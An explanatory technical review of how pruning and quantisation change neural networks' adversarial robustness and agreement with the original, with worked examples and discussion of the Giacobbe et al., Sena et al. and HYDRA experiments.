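# Adversarial robustness and equivalence of neural networks after pruning and quantisation

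## How networks are compressed, and what it means to preserve their behaviour

A neural network is a function computed in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a non-linear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero. The results, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final outputs come close to the right answers. A classifier outputs one score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

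Networks that perform well tend to be large. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, put the largest publicly known language models of late 2025 at around a trillion weights, and even a modest image classifier can strain the memory and battery of a small device. Developers therefore compress a network between training and deployment. Pruning removes weights, individually or in groups, while quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. Both change the function that the network computes, and developers usually judge the change by accuracy, the share of test inputs that the compressed network classifies correctly. High accuracy does not guarantee that the compressed network still resists inputs altered to fool it, or that it gives the same answers as the original.

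### Pruning

Magnitude pruning, the simplest way to choose which weights to remove, ranks the weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero until the network reaches a target sparsity. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) defines sparsity as the number of pruned weights divided by the original total. The reasoning behind magnitude pruning is that a weight near zero adds little to a neuron's weighted sum. This is only a rule of thumb, because each weight is multiplied by an activation before it enters the sum. A weight of 0.01 multiplied by an activation of 100 adds 1 to the sum, while a weight of 0.5 multiplied by an activation of 0.1 adds 0.05.

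The modern pruning method comes from Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained a network, deleted every connection whose weight fell below a threshold, and retrained the rest. On AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, this cut 61 million weights to 6.7 million, while the error rate on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, went from 42.78% to 42.77%. Without retraining, accuracy began to drop when about a third of the connections remained, but retraining delayed the drop until about a tenth remained. Repeating the cycle of pruning and retraining in smaller steps raised the reduction on AlexNet from fivefold to ninefold.

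Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, found that nearly all the methods in the 81 papers they surveyed derive from this recipe. They write the original network as f(x; W) and the pruned one as f(x; M ⊙ W′), where M is a mask of zeros and ones and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. W′ differs from W because retraining also changes the surviving weights. It normally fits them to the correct labels of the training data, and nothing in the objective ties them to the original network's outputs. The retrained network can therefore correct some of the original's mistakes and make new ones on other inputs without losing accuracy.

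Removing individual weights from a network leaves scattered zeros, which save storage but often little time. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), this kind of pruning speeds up a network only at extreme sparsity and with specialised data structures. Structured pruning removes whole neurons or whole filters (the small grids of weights that an image network slides across a picture). The remaining matrices are smaller but still dense, so ordinary hardware handles them well. However, structured pruning allows less choice over which weights to remove. *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) reports that it typically does worse than removing individual weights at equal sparsity.

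Structured pruning can be done without retraining or any data. The experiments in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks* (2026) started with ten networks trained to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Each network had a different random seed and three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Pruning removed the same number of neurons from every hidden layer. Two of the pruning rules scored neurons by the norm of their weights, either the sum of the absolute values or the square root of the sum of squares, and random removal served as a comparison. The paper measured accuracy on the 10,000 MNIST test images.

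Compressed networks are usually judged by their accuracy. In *SimCert*, Li, Song and Li (2026) define pruning as maximising the pruned network's accuracy on a dataset, subject to a limit on resource use. The formula includes neither robustness nor agreement with the original network. Nearly all the papers that Blalock and colleagues surveyed also measured quality by top-1 or top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the network ranks the correct label first or among the first five.

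### Quantisation

Networks usually train with 16-bit or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, calculate that a move from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory by a factor of 4 and the cost of matrix multiplication by a factor of 16. The standard scheme divides a weight w by a step size s, rounds to the nearest integer, and clips the integer to the range that b bits can hold:

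q = clip(round(w / s), −2ᵇ⁻¹, 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

The device stores q, and the network behaves as though the weight were ŵ = s × q. A common variant adds an integer offset, called the zero-point, so that the range need not be centred on zero.

With 4 bits, the integers run from −8 to 7. The table shows three weights rounded by hand, first with a step of 0.10 and then with a step of 0.14.

| Weight | Step 0.10 | Error | Step 0.14 | Error |
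|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 3.7 → 4 → 0.40 | +0.03 | 2.64 → 3 → 0.42 | +0.05 |
| −0.52 | −5.2 → −5 → −0.50 | +0.02 | −3.71 → −4 → −0.56 | −0.04 |
| 0.94 | 9.4 → 9, clipped to 7 → 0.70 | −0.24 | 6.71 → 7 → 0.98 | +0.04 |

A weight inside the range moves by at most half a step, while one outside it, such as 0.94 in the first case, moves by the distance it overshoots the range. The larger step brings all three weights inside the range but makes the two small ones less precise.

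Post-training quantisation applies this scheme to a finished network. *OneComp* (2026) reports that a typical run takes minutes to hours and doesn't need the original training data. It does require choosing the step sizes and, in the better methods, whether to round each weight up or down. Nagel and colleagues describe both choices as minimising a local error. The step size is usually chosen to minimise the mean squared difference between the original and rounded numbers. To choose the direction of rounding, a method named AdaRound minimises the expected squared change in a layer's output, estimated on a calibration set of perhaps 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images. With 4-bit weights, the image classifier ResNet-18 scored 23.99% on ImageNet after rounding to the nearest step and 68.60% after AdaRound, compared with 69.68% at full precision.

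An average over calibration inputs can still hide a bad case. In the table, the step of 0.14 leaves errors of +0.05, −0.04 and +0.04. On the input (1, 1, 1), two of them cancel and the neuron's sum changes by 0.05. On the input (1, −1, 1), all three add up and the sum changes by 0.13. Inputs of the second kind barely affect the mean if they are rare in the calibration set, but an attacker can search for them. The problem gets worse with depth. *Efficient Tuning Before Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization for Stochastic Gradient Descent-optimized Models* (2026) describes a recent method, QEP, based on the premise that layer-by-layer errors compound along the network. QEP changes each layer's objective to compensate for the error that has already built up, but it still needs a safeguard against overfitting the calibration data.

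Quantisation-aware training takes more computation than post-training quantisation but usually loses less accuracy at low bit widths. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight but computes the outputs with rounded copies. The loss, the number that training reduces, therefore includes the effect of rounding. But the rounding function has zero slope almost everywhere, so the gradient used to adjust the weights vanishes. The usual remedy, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1 inside the clipping range.

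This procedure minimises error on the training task. Some versions use distillation, in which the quantised network learns to imitate the original network's outputs. Distillation does reward agreement between the two networks, but only on average over the training inputs.

Song and colleagues argue that task scores alone are insufficient. They cite 4-bit language models whose perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word, hardly changes while their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fall substantially. Their checklist for future papers includes the full quantisation settings, at least two bit widths, a diagnostic of internal error, a measurement of efficiency and, for language models, a reasoning benchmark, but no test on adversarial inputs. For Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, they separately advise measuring the KL divergence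 between the outputs of the original and quantised networks. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This is the closest they come to a test of equivalence, but it covers only the inputs in the test.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) note that people often cannot see the change, and that a network without special training may give the wrong answer with high confidence.

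To make "slightly" exact, let ‖x′ − x‖∞ stand for the largest change to any single pixel between an image x and an altered image x′, and let class(f, x) be the class to which the network f gives its highest score on x. Then f is locally robust at x, with radius r, if

class(f, x′) = class(f, x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ r.

The set of all such x′ is the neighbourhood of x. The definition of robustness also works with other measures of distance. It does not depend on the correct label, so a network can be robust around an image it misclassifies. Robust accuracy accounts for both robustness and correctness by measuring the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change.

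An attack searches the neighbourhood for an input x′ that the network assigns to a different class. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, computes which small change to the pixels would most increase the network's error, takes a step in that direction, moves back inside the neighbourhood if the step has left it, and repeats. If the search finds such an x′, anyone can confirm the result by running the network on it. If it finds nothing, that is weak evidence that no such x′ exists, because an attack tries only a tiny fraction of the possible images. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible grey levels. If every pixel can change by one level, each has at least two possible values, so the neighbourhood contains at least 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

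Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy. If a network misclassifies 50 of 1,000 test images without any attack, and an attack succeeds on another 350, its robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack can only lower that figure. An attack may also fail because rounding has flattened the slope it needs to follow. A network can then look robust merely because its gradients are useless to the attack, an effect called gradient masking. The choice of attack matters for the older evidence on compression, which Pavlitska and colleagues found contradictory. In their review, two of the studies that reported a benefit from pruning gave no results for PGD.

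A proof of robustness has to cover every input in the neighbourhood. If a neuron has the weights 0.37, −0.52 and 0.94, and each of its three inputs can move by at most 0.1, its sum can move by at most 0.1 × (0.37 + 0.52 + 0.94) = 0.183. Verification programs carry such bounds through every layer to the final scores. If the bounds guarantee that one class keeps the highest score throughout the neighbourhood, the network is robust there, but if they are too loose to guarantee this, it remains unknown whether the network is robust.

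### Equivalence, and why accuracy does not settle it

Let f be the original network, g the compressed one, X a set of inputs, and fᵢ(x) the score that f gives to class i. Agreement between f and g comes in three strengths:

- Exact equivalence: fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(x) for every class i and every x in X.
- ε-equivalence: |fᵢ(x) − gᵢ(x)| ≤ ε for every class i and every x in X.
- Top-1 equivalence: class(f, x) = class(g, x) for every x in X.

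Definitions vary slightly. Li and colleagues require the difference to be at most ε, as here, while *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) requires it to be strictly smaller than ε and allows other ways of measuring its size.

Compression seldom preserves a network's function exactly, but some changes to a network do. Deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has no effect on the output. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Nagel and colleagues use this kind of rescaling to prepare networks for quantisation. At full precision, MobileNetV2, a small image classifier, scored 71.72% on ImageNet before rescaling and 71.70% after. After 8-bit quantisation, it scored 0.12% without rescaling and 69.91% with it. The effect of rounding therefore depends on which weights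 represent the function, and two networks that agree almost perfectly before quantisation can differ greatly after it.

Neither of the weaker properties implies the other. Scores of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by 0.02 but give different classes, while scores of (10, 0) and (1, 0) differ by 9 but give the same class. How a developer can check agreement depends on X. If X is a test set, the developer can run both networks on it. If X contains every image in a neighbourhood, the developer needs a proof. Teuber and colleagues show that this problem is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

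Equal accuracy does not show that a compressed network behaves like the original. Suppose two classifiers each get 94 of 100 inputs right. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If their errors fall on entirely different inputs, they disagree on 12 of the 100. If they are wrong on the same 6 inputs and choose the same wrong classes, they never disagree. If their errors were independent, exactly one classifier would be right on about 11.3% of inputs (2 × 0.94 × 0.06), which is close to the maximum. A compressed network normally shares some of the original's errors, and only a direct comparison of their outputs can establish how many.

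Accuracy doesn't measure robustness either. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, and the test set consists of 0, which belongs to class A, and 1, which belongs to class B. One classifier outputs B for any input above 0.5 and A otherwise, while another uses a threshold of 0.05. Both score 100%. If an input can change by up to 0.1, the first classifier's output stays the same at both points, but the second's switches from A to B when 0 becomes 0.1.

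### The margin rule

The margin is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. It links a bound on how far the scores move to a guarantee about the class. Suppose that f chooses class k on input x with margin m, and that compression moves every score by at most ε. The score of k can fall by at most ε, and the score of any rival j can rise by at most ε. Therefore

gₖ(x) − gⱼ(x) ≥ (fₖ(x) − ε) − (fⱼ(x) + ε) ≥ m − 2ε.

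If m is greater than 2ε, the right-hand side is positive for every rival, and g must also choose k.

Suppose a network scores its chosen class 1.0 and the runner-up 0.5, a margin of 0.5, and compression changes each score by at most ε. With ε = 0.2, the worst case is 0.8 against 0.7, so the class stays the same. With ε = 0.3, the worst case is 0.7 against 0.8, so the class can change. It might not, because the margin would still be 0.5 if both scores rose by 0.3. The bound therefore guarantees the same class only when 2ε is less than the margin. The value of ε also means little without the scale of the scores, since a shift of 0.2 is trivial when margins are around 10 but serious when they are around 0.5.

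The same argument extends a robustness proof from the original network to the compressed one, provided that the margin and the equivalence both hold across the neighbourhood. Suppose a verifier has proved that f chooses k with a margin above 2ε at every x′ within distance r of x, and that f and g are ε-equivalent on that same set. By the margin rule, g also chooses k at every such x′, so it is locally robust at x with radius r and needs no separate robustness proof.

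A bound on the difference at x alone would not be enough, because the two networks might drift apart a short distance away, which is where an attacker would look. An ordinary robustness proof for f is not enough either. It shows that the margin stays above zero, whereas the transfer needs it to stay above 2ε. (Top-1 equivalence over the whole neighbourhood would do without the extra margin, since g then copies every answer that f gives there.)

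The extra margin can considerably reduce the provable radius. Suppose that f has a margin of 0.5 at x, and that the margin shrinks by at most 5 per unit of distance, so it is at least 0.5 − 5t at distance t. The original network is then provably robust at every distance below 0.1. For a compressed network with ε = 0.2, the requirement becomes 0.5 − 5t > 0.4, which holds only for t below 0.02. The provable radius has shrunk by four-fifths, even though compression has not changed the answer at x. The compressed network may be robust much further out, but showing this would require a tighter ε or a proof about the compressed network itself.

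## Robustness of a digit classifier quantised to six to ten bits

A network's robustness does not always decline steadily as it loses bits. A property proved at 6 bits can fail at 8, and a property of the original network can fail after mild quantisation. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020) showed this in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* with a counterexample small enough to work through by hand, then measured how often the problem arises in a classifier of handwritten digits.

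The trouble starts with rounding a single number. In the fixed-point arithmetic studied, numbers with one, two or three fractional bits come in steps of a half, a quarter or an eighth. For example, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit and to 1/4 with two. With three, it lies exactly halfway between 1/4 and 3/8, and rounding the tie upwards gives 3/8. As bits are added, the error never grows in size, but it goes from positive to negative and back, and its sign determines whether a class's score rises or falls.

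### A small network worked by hand

The example network has one input and two outputs. One output copies the input. The other is independent of it and comes from multiplying a constant of 1/2 four times in succession, truncating each result to the available fractional bits. The weights all fit into one fractional bit, so only the intermediate results lose precision.

| Step | Real numbers, or 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
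|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 → 1/2 |
| Multiply by −1, add 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 → 1/4 | 3/4 → 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

With two fractional bits, truncation happens after the multiplication by −1 and lowers the output, but with one fractional bit, the first truncation happens before the multiplication, which turns the decrease into an increase. In both cases, the value entering the final step is off by 1/8, and the last weight increases this error to 1.

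Suppose the two outputs are the scores of two classes. At the input 3/2, the constant output has the higher score at every precision. If an attacker can change the input by up to 1, the copied score can rise to 5/2. This is below the constant scores of 3 and 4, so the network is robust in real arithmetic and with one or three fractional bits. With two fractional bits, the constant score is only 2, so the network is vulnerable.

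At the input 9/2, with changes of up to 2, the verdicts reverse. The copied score wins at first, and the attacker can lower it to 5/2. That puts it below 3 and 4 but not below 2, so only the network with two fractional bits is robust. An attack can also fail to carry over between two vulnerable versions: lowering the input to 7/2 fools the network with one fractional bit but not the one with three. (The published text at one point gives the values to beat as 3/8 and 1/2, which belong to the previous layer. The argument needs 3 and 4.)

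In the first neighbourhood, the original network's margin shrinks to 3 − 5/2 = 1/2, while quantisation moves a score by 1. The margin rule therefore cannot guarantee that the class stays the same. Whether it does depends on the direction of the quantisation error.

Robustness can also depend on the rounding rule. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that computes ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂) and must output at least 2.7 for the input (0.749, 0.498). In real arithmetic it outputs 2.745, but with 6 fractional bits it outputs about 2.69 and fails. This is consistent with truncating the inputs to 47/64 and 31/64. Rounding them to the nearest 1/64 would instead give 48/64 and 32/64, and the network would pass with an output of 2.75.

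A proof of robustness therefore applies to a network together with the arithmetic that runs it. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) make this point in general terms in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*. Even 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can invalidate a proof made for real numbers. The paper cites Jia and Rinard, who in 2020 crafted adversarial examples for the floating-point version of a network that was provably robust in exact arithmetic.

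### The MNIST experiment

The digit classifier has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, followed by hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 10 outputs. The paper's total of 890 neurons includes the inputs, so only 106 neurons compute anything. Giacobbe and colleagues trained the network in floating point, where it classified 94.7% of the test images correctly. They then quantised the trained network to between 6 and 10 bits, of which 2 to 6 were fractional. The pixels kept their original 8 bits.

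A solver that reproduces the integer arithmetic bit by bit tested whether small pixel changes could make the quantised network answer wrongly. Each pixel could change by at most one grey level in the first 200 test images and by at most two in the next 100. For each image, the solver either found such a change or proved that none exists. Reluplex, a verifier that works in real arithmetic, ran the same test on the original network.

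The median check took 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10. These times required regrouping each neuron's long sum into a balanced tree of smaller sums; with the usual order, the solver ran out of time on every check above 6 bits. At least one method exceeded the limit of 16 hours per check on 56 of the 300 images, so the comparison covers only the other 244. If the excluded images tend to lie near a decision boundary, as seems likely, they are the ones whose verdicts quantisation was most likely to change.

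| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 73.4% | 91.8% | 92.2% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Robust accuracy | 69.7% | 86.5% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Robust in the original, vulnerable once quantised | 25.0% | 6.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | – |
| Vulnerable in the original, robust once quantised | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | – |

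The robustness verdict for the original network was wrong for the quantised network on 69 images at 6 bits, 20 at 7 bits, 8 at 8 bits, and 2 each at 9 and 10 bits. Each image is 0.4% of the sample.

Most of the 25.0% at 6 bits reflects lost accuracy. The figures appear to count an image as vulnerable if the network misclassifies it even without perturbation. The 6-bit network classified 179 images correctly and 170 robustly, so only 9 were correct but vulnerable. At least 52 of the 61 images that went from robust to vulnerable must therefore have been misclassified without perturbation, and an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed those errors without any proof.

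The 7-bit network is a better test, because a developer might well accept its standard accuracy of 91.8%. It classifies 7 fewer images correctly than the original and 12 fewer robustly. A small perturbation can change 13 of its correct answers, compared with 8 for the original and 7 to 10 at the other precisions. Giacobbe and colleagues report a gap of 3 to 4 points between standard and robust accuracy throughout, but at 7 bits it is 5.3 points. However, the 7-bit network has only five more vulnerable answers than the original, which is too few to show that 7 bits is especially fragile.

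They also point out that standard accuracy passes 90% at 7 bits, while robust accuracy does so only at 9. This is a good reason not to choose a bit width by standard accuracy, but the 90% threshold exaggerates the difference, because the original network exceeded it by 4.7 points on standard accuracy and by only 1.4 on robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy over the whole sample never falls as the number of bits rises, but individual images can go from robust to vulnerable. Giacobbe and colleagues report that some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10, without saying how many. At 7 bits, four images were robust although the original network was vulnerable on them. At 9 bits there was only one such image, so at least three switched from robust to vulnerable between 7 and 9 bits. A similar count shows that at most five did. Some of these may simply be images that the 7-bit network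 classified correctly and the 9-bit network did not.

Some attacks found for the original network failed on the quantised one, even on images where both networks were vulnerable. This happened for 1 of 13 such images at 6 bits (8%), 1 of 17 at 7 bits (6%), 2 of 20 at 8 bits (10%), and 4 of 20 at both 9 and 10 bits (20%). Giacobbe and colleagues infer that attacks must be more precisely targeted when the network is more precise, but the trend depends on a difference of only three images.

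The solver's verdicts also provide a check on a gradient-based attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method, which works much like PGD. The published results need correcting because the rows for 6 to 9 bits add up to between 100.8% and 101.6%. In each row the excess equals the share of missed attacks, so the column for successful attacks almost certainly includes the missed ones. If so, the attack missed 3 of 74 vulnerable images at 6 bits, 4 of 33 at 7 bits, 2 of 27 at 8 bits, 2 of 21 at 9 bits and none at 10 bits.

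These rates look low because most of the vulnerable images at 6 bits were misclassified even without an attack. If the misses all fall among the vulnerable images that were classified correctly before perturbation, the attack failed on about a third of those images at 6 and 7 bits (3 of 9 and 4 of 13). These counts are small but consistent with gradient masking.

### A worst-case gap in predicted grades

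Giacobbe and colleagues also tested a property unrelated to attackers. They trained a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons on data from 1,000 students to predict mathematics scores out of 100. The inputs included gender, the parents' education, lunch plans and whether the student had taken a preparation course. In the data, female students scored 63.63 on average and male students 68.73.

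Giacobbe and colleagues tested how far the network's predictions could differ between two students who were identical except for gender. They gave the solver two copies of the network and had it search for such a pair whose predictions were more than β points apart. They raised β until the solver proved that no such pair existed.

| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
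| Mean test error (points) | 4.46 | 4.14 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.59 |
| Proven bound on the gender gap (points) | 22 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 15 |

The bound rises by 7 points as precision falls, while the test error stays within half a point and is highest at 10 bits, where the bound is lowest. Someone who chose the bit width by test error would pick 7 bits without knowing that the worst-case gap was 2 points wider than at 9 bits. The paper's text gives the largest gap as 21, but its table has 22.

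The bound covers every combination of features that the inputs allow, so the pair with the widest gap may not resemble any real students. A gap of 15 points remains at 10 bits, so quantisation did not create the bias. The paper gives no bound at full precision, so it is unclear how much of the bias the network had before quantisation. The results come from a single network, trained with a 7-bit quantisation-aware scheme, so the steady rise from 15 to 22 points could be specific to that network.

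### Flowers and vowels

Sena and colleagues tested many more bit widths on even smaller networks. One, called Iris, has layers of 4, 7 and 3 neurons and identifies three species of iris from the length and width of their petals and sepals. The other, called Vocalic, has layers of 25, 10, 4 and 5 neurons and recognises five vowels in images of 5 by 5 pixels. Sena and colleagues drew boxes of increasing size around a typical example of each class, 27 for Iris and 25 for Vocalic. They then used a program for checking software to try to prove, at every bit width up to 32, that the network gives the right class everywhere in each box.

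Some of the verdicts were erratic:

| Box | Network gives the right class throughout | Program finds a counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Iris versicolor, size 40 | 6, 8, and 12 to 32 bits | 7, and 9 to 11 bits |
| Iris virginica, size 40 | 6, 8, 9, and 11 to 32 bits | 7 and 10 bits |
| Iris setosa, size 50 | 6, 7 and 32 bits | 8 to 31 bits |
| Letter U, size 20 | 7, 8, 10, and 12 to 32 bits | 9 and 11 bits |
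| Letter A, size 20 | 7 to 13 bits | 14 to 32 bits, except for two timeouts |

Ten of the 27 Iris boxes and 7 of the 25 Vocalic boxes received both verdicts at some point. Another 9 Vocalic boxes varied only between a counterexample and a timeout, which does not show whether their robustness changed.

The shortest word lengths account for some of the reversals. The Iris network needs 6 bits for the whole-number part of its values, so the 6-bit version has no fractional bits. Its inputs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, must then be whole numbers, which leaves very few distinct inputs in any box. The program classified all 27 boxes as safe at this setting, but that is little evidence about the robustness of a usable version of the network. From 8 bits upwards, 4 Iris boxes and 6 Vocalic boxes were still classified as safe at some word lengths and unsafe at others.

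Sena and colleagues suggest that slightly smaller versions of these boxes would be safe and slightly larger ones unsafe, so any small change to the network can change the verdict. This fits the hand-worked example and makes the reversals less alarming than they look. A yes-or-no verdict at a fixed size cannot distinguish a large loss of robustness from a tiny one. *QVIP* (2022), a later exact verifier for quantised networks, offers a more informative measure, the largest radius at which the network is still robust around a given input. A box whose verdict flips back and forth might show only a negligible change in this radius.

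The explanation does not predict which boxes will change verdict, and Sena and colleagues acknowledge that no known technique can. They advise testing a set of properties at several bit widths and choosing the narrowest width at which the verdicts have stopped changing. That width is 12 bits for most Iris boxes and 14 for Vocalic, but the verdict for the large setosa box changed between 31 and 32 bits.

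The "safe" verdicts are also somewhat uncertain, because Sena and colleagues replaced the networks' curved activation functions with lookup tables to make the proofs feasible. They confirmed that their counterexamples also fool the networks without lookup tables, but a "safe" verdict has no comparable check. When they made the tables coarser, one of 75 Vocalic verdicts changed. They nevertheless conclude that safety is mostly stable across bit widths, and that aggressive quantisation is defensible if accompanied by some verification. Their conclusion is compatible with the results of Giacobbe and colleagues, who found that only 2 of 244 verdicts changed at 9 and 10 bits.

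### What the small networks imply for larger ones

A single counterexample, even from a small network, refutes a general rule, so robustness in the original network, or in a version with more or fewer bits, does not guarantee robustness in a quantised one. A large network might still stay robust on nearly every input after quantisation, but that would need separate evidence.

The frequencies generalise much less well to other quantisation methods and networks. The MNIST experiment used the same number of fractional bits throughout the network and truncated every sum. Better methods such as AdaRound can lose far less accuracy, even with 4-bit weights, than the 21 points the digit classifier lost at 6 bits. In a larger network, errors can also build up over more layers but have more chances to cancel, and these experiments do not show which effect is larger.

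Giacobbe and colleagues also trained a convolutional network for the same digits, with 2,238 neurons and an accuracy of 98.56%. At 6 bits, they proved 99% of the tested images robust, whereas the smaller classifier had a robust accuracy of 69.7%. At 7 bits and above, every check timed out, and Reluplex failed on the unquantised network because of numerical instability. They therefore could not determine whether quantisation had made this network more or less robust.

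No one appears to have repeated the MNIST experiment in 2025 or 2026, and a likely reason is the amount of computation that exact proofs require. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) still describes exact methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) reports that quantisation does not make verification easier in theory.

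*ProCerDCL* (2026) uses sampling, which takes less computation, to certify with a stated probability how 8-bit networks behave under randomly drawn perturbations. Its certified radii are larger than the perturbation an attack needs in a well-chosen direction, so adversarial examples can exist within them. This kind of certificate therefore cannot establish whether quantisation preserved robustness in the sense that Giacobbe and colleagues tested.

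Recent experiments on somewhat larger networks tested the effect of random noise in the computation, which is a weaker test than a deliberate attack. In *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025), an 8-bit version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, tolerated more noise than a 4-bit version, and 16 bits brought no further gain. The study also measured how much noise two larger classifiers, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, could withstand. With scaling factors that adapt to the activations, one of them tolerated slightly more noise at 4 bits than at 8 (0.031 against 0.024), while the other tolerated clearly less (0.281 against 0.452). *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* appears to describe the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation. It reports that training with noise raised the tolerable level across three networks from between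 0.15 and 0.49 to between 2.6 and 3.0, far more than any choice of bit width did.

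## Adversarially trained image classifiers after pruning

The digit classifier that Giacobbe and colleagues tested was trained only on ordinary images, yet it withstood changes of one or two grey levels on most of them. Ordinary training gives photograph classifiers much less robustness. In *HYDRA*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-16 image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.0% of the test images correctly, but none once a PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Such a network has no robustness at this radius that pruning could reduce. Developers who want robustness usually have to train for it, which raises the question of how much survives when most of the weights are removed.

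### Adversarial training and the choice of weights

Adversarial training reduces the loss L on the worst altered version of each training image instead of on the image itself:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ r of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label and δᵢ is the attacker's change to the image, which may not exceed the radius r at any pixel. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the developer tries to solve the outer minimisation. The training program runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images, and then attacks again, because the old adversarial examples may no longer fool the updated network. PGD does not always find the worst change, so adversarial training does not guarantee robustness.

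An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images, while a robust one also has to keep its decision boundary outside a box around each image. *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024) argues that this takes a more complex boundary, which is harder to form with fewer weights. Sehwag and colleagues measured the effect by training small networks from scratch at several sparsities. With three-quarters of the weights missing, a network reached 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy but only 74% of its robust accuracy.

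A robust objective can also rank the weights differently from magnitude pruning. Suppose that a classifier computes the score 0.8a + 0.2b from inputs a and b, and that a positive score gives the right class. At a = 0.15 and b = 0.5, the large weight contributes 0.12 and the small one 0.10. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 can reduce these contributions to 0.04 and 0.08. If one weight has to be removed, keeping the large one gives the higher clean score, but keeping the small one gives the higher score under attack.

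### HYDRA

Sehwag and colleagues therefore let the robust loss itself decide which weights to remove. Their method looks for the mask m that solves

min over m of the average of L_robust(θ ⊙ m, x, y), where m contains at most k ones.

Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, so HYDRA trains a score for each weight:

1. Train the full network adversarially, with 100 passes through the data.
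2. Give each weight a score proportional to the weight itself.
3. Freeze the weights and train the scores for 20 passes. Each computation uses only the weights with the largest scores in absolute value, but the gradient of the robust loss updates every score, so a weight that has dropped out can return.
4. Remove the weights with the lowest scores, taking the same share from every layer.
5. Fine-tune the surviving weights adversarially for another 100 passes.

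Without the third step, the method is magnitude pruning, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the search. The table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and 10 random starting points, at a radius of 8/255.

| Weights removed | HYDRA | Magnitude pruning | Equally sparse network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80.5 / 49.5 | 78.8 / 47.7 | 74.7 / 45.6 |
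| 95% | 78.9 / 48.7 | 76.7 / 45.2 | 71.5 / 42.3 |
| 99% | 73.2 / 41.7 | 63.2 / 34.1 | 34.4 / 24.6 |

The unpruned network had a clean accuracy of 82.7% and a robust accuracy of 51.9%. Removing 99% of its 15.3 million weights with HYDRA lowered clean accuracy by 9.5 points and robust accuracy by 10.2, while magnitude pruning lowered them by 19.5 and 17.8. The HYDRA network lost proportionally more robust accuracy, keeping 80% of it compared with 89% of its clean accuracy. The paper doesn't report how often the pruned and original networks agree, but the fall in clean accuracy means that the HYDRA network gave a different answer on at least 9.5% of the test images.

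HYDRA's search depends heavily on its initial scores. When these were random, it did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% and 95% sparsity and only two to three points better at 99%. HYDRA thus corrects the magnitude ranking more than it replaces it. Like magnitude pruning, it removes the very smallest weights, but it also removes some large weights and keeps smaller ones instead.

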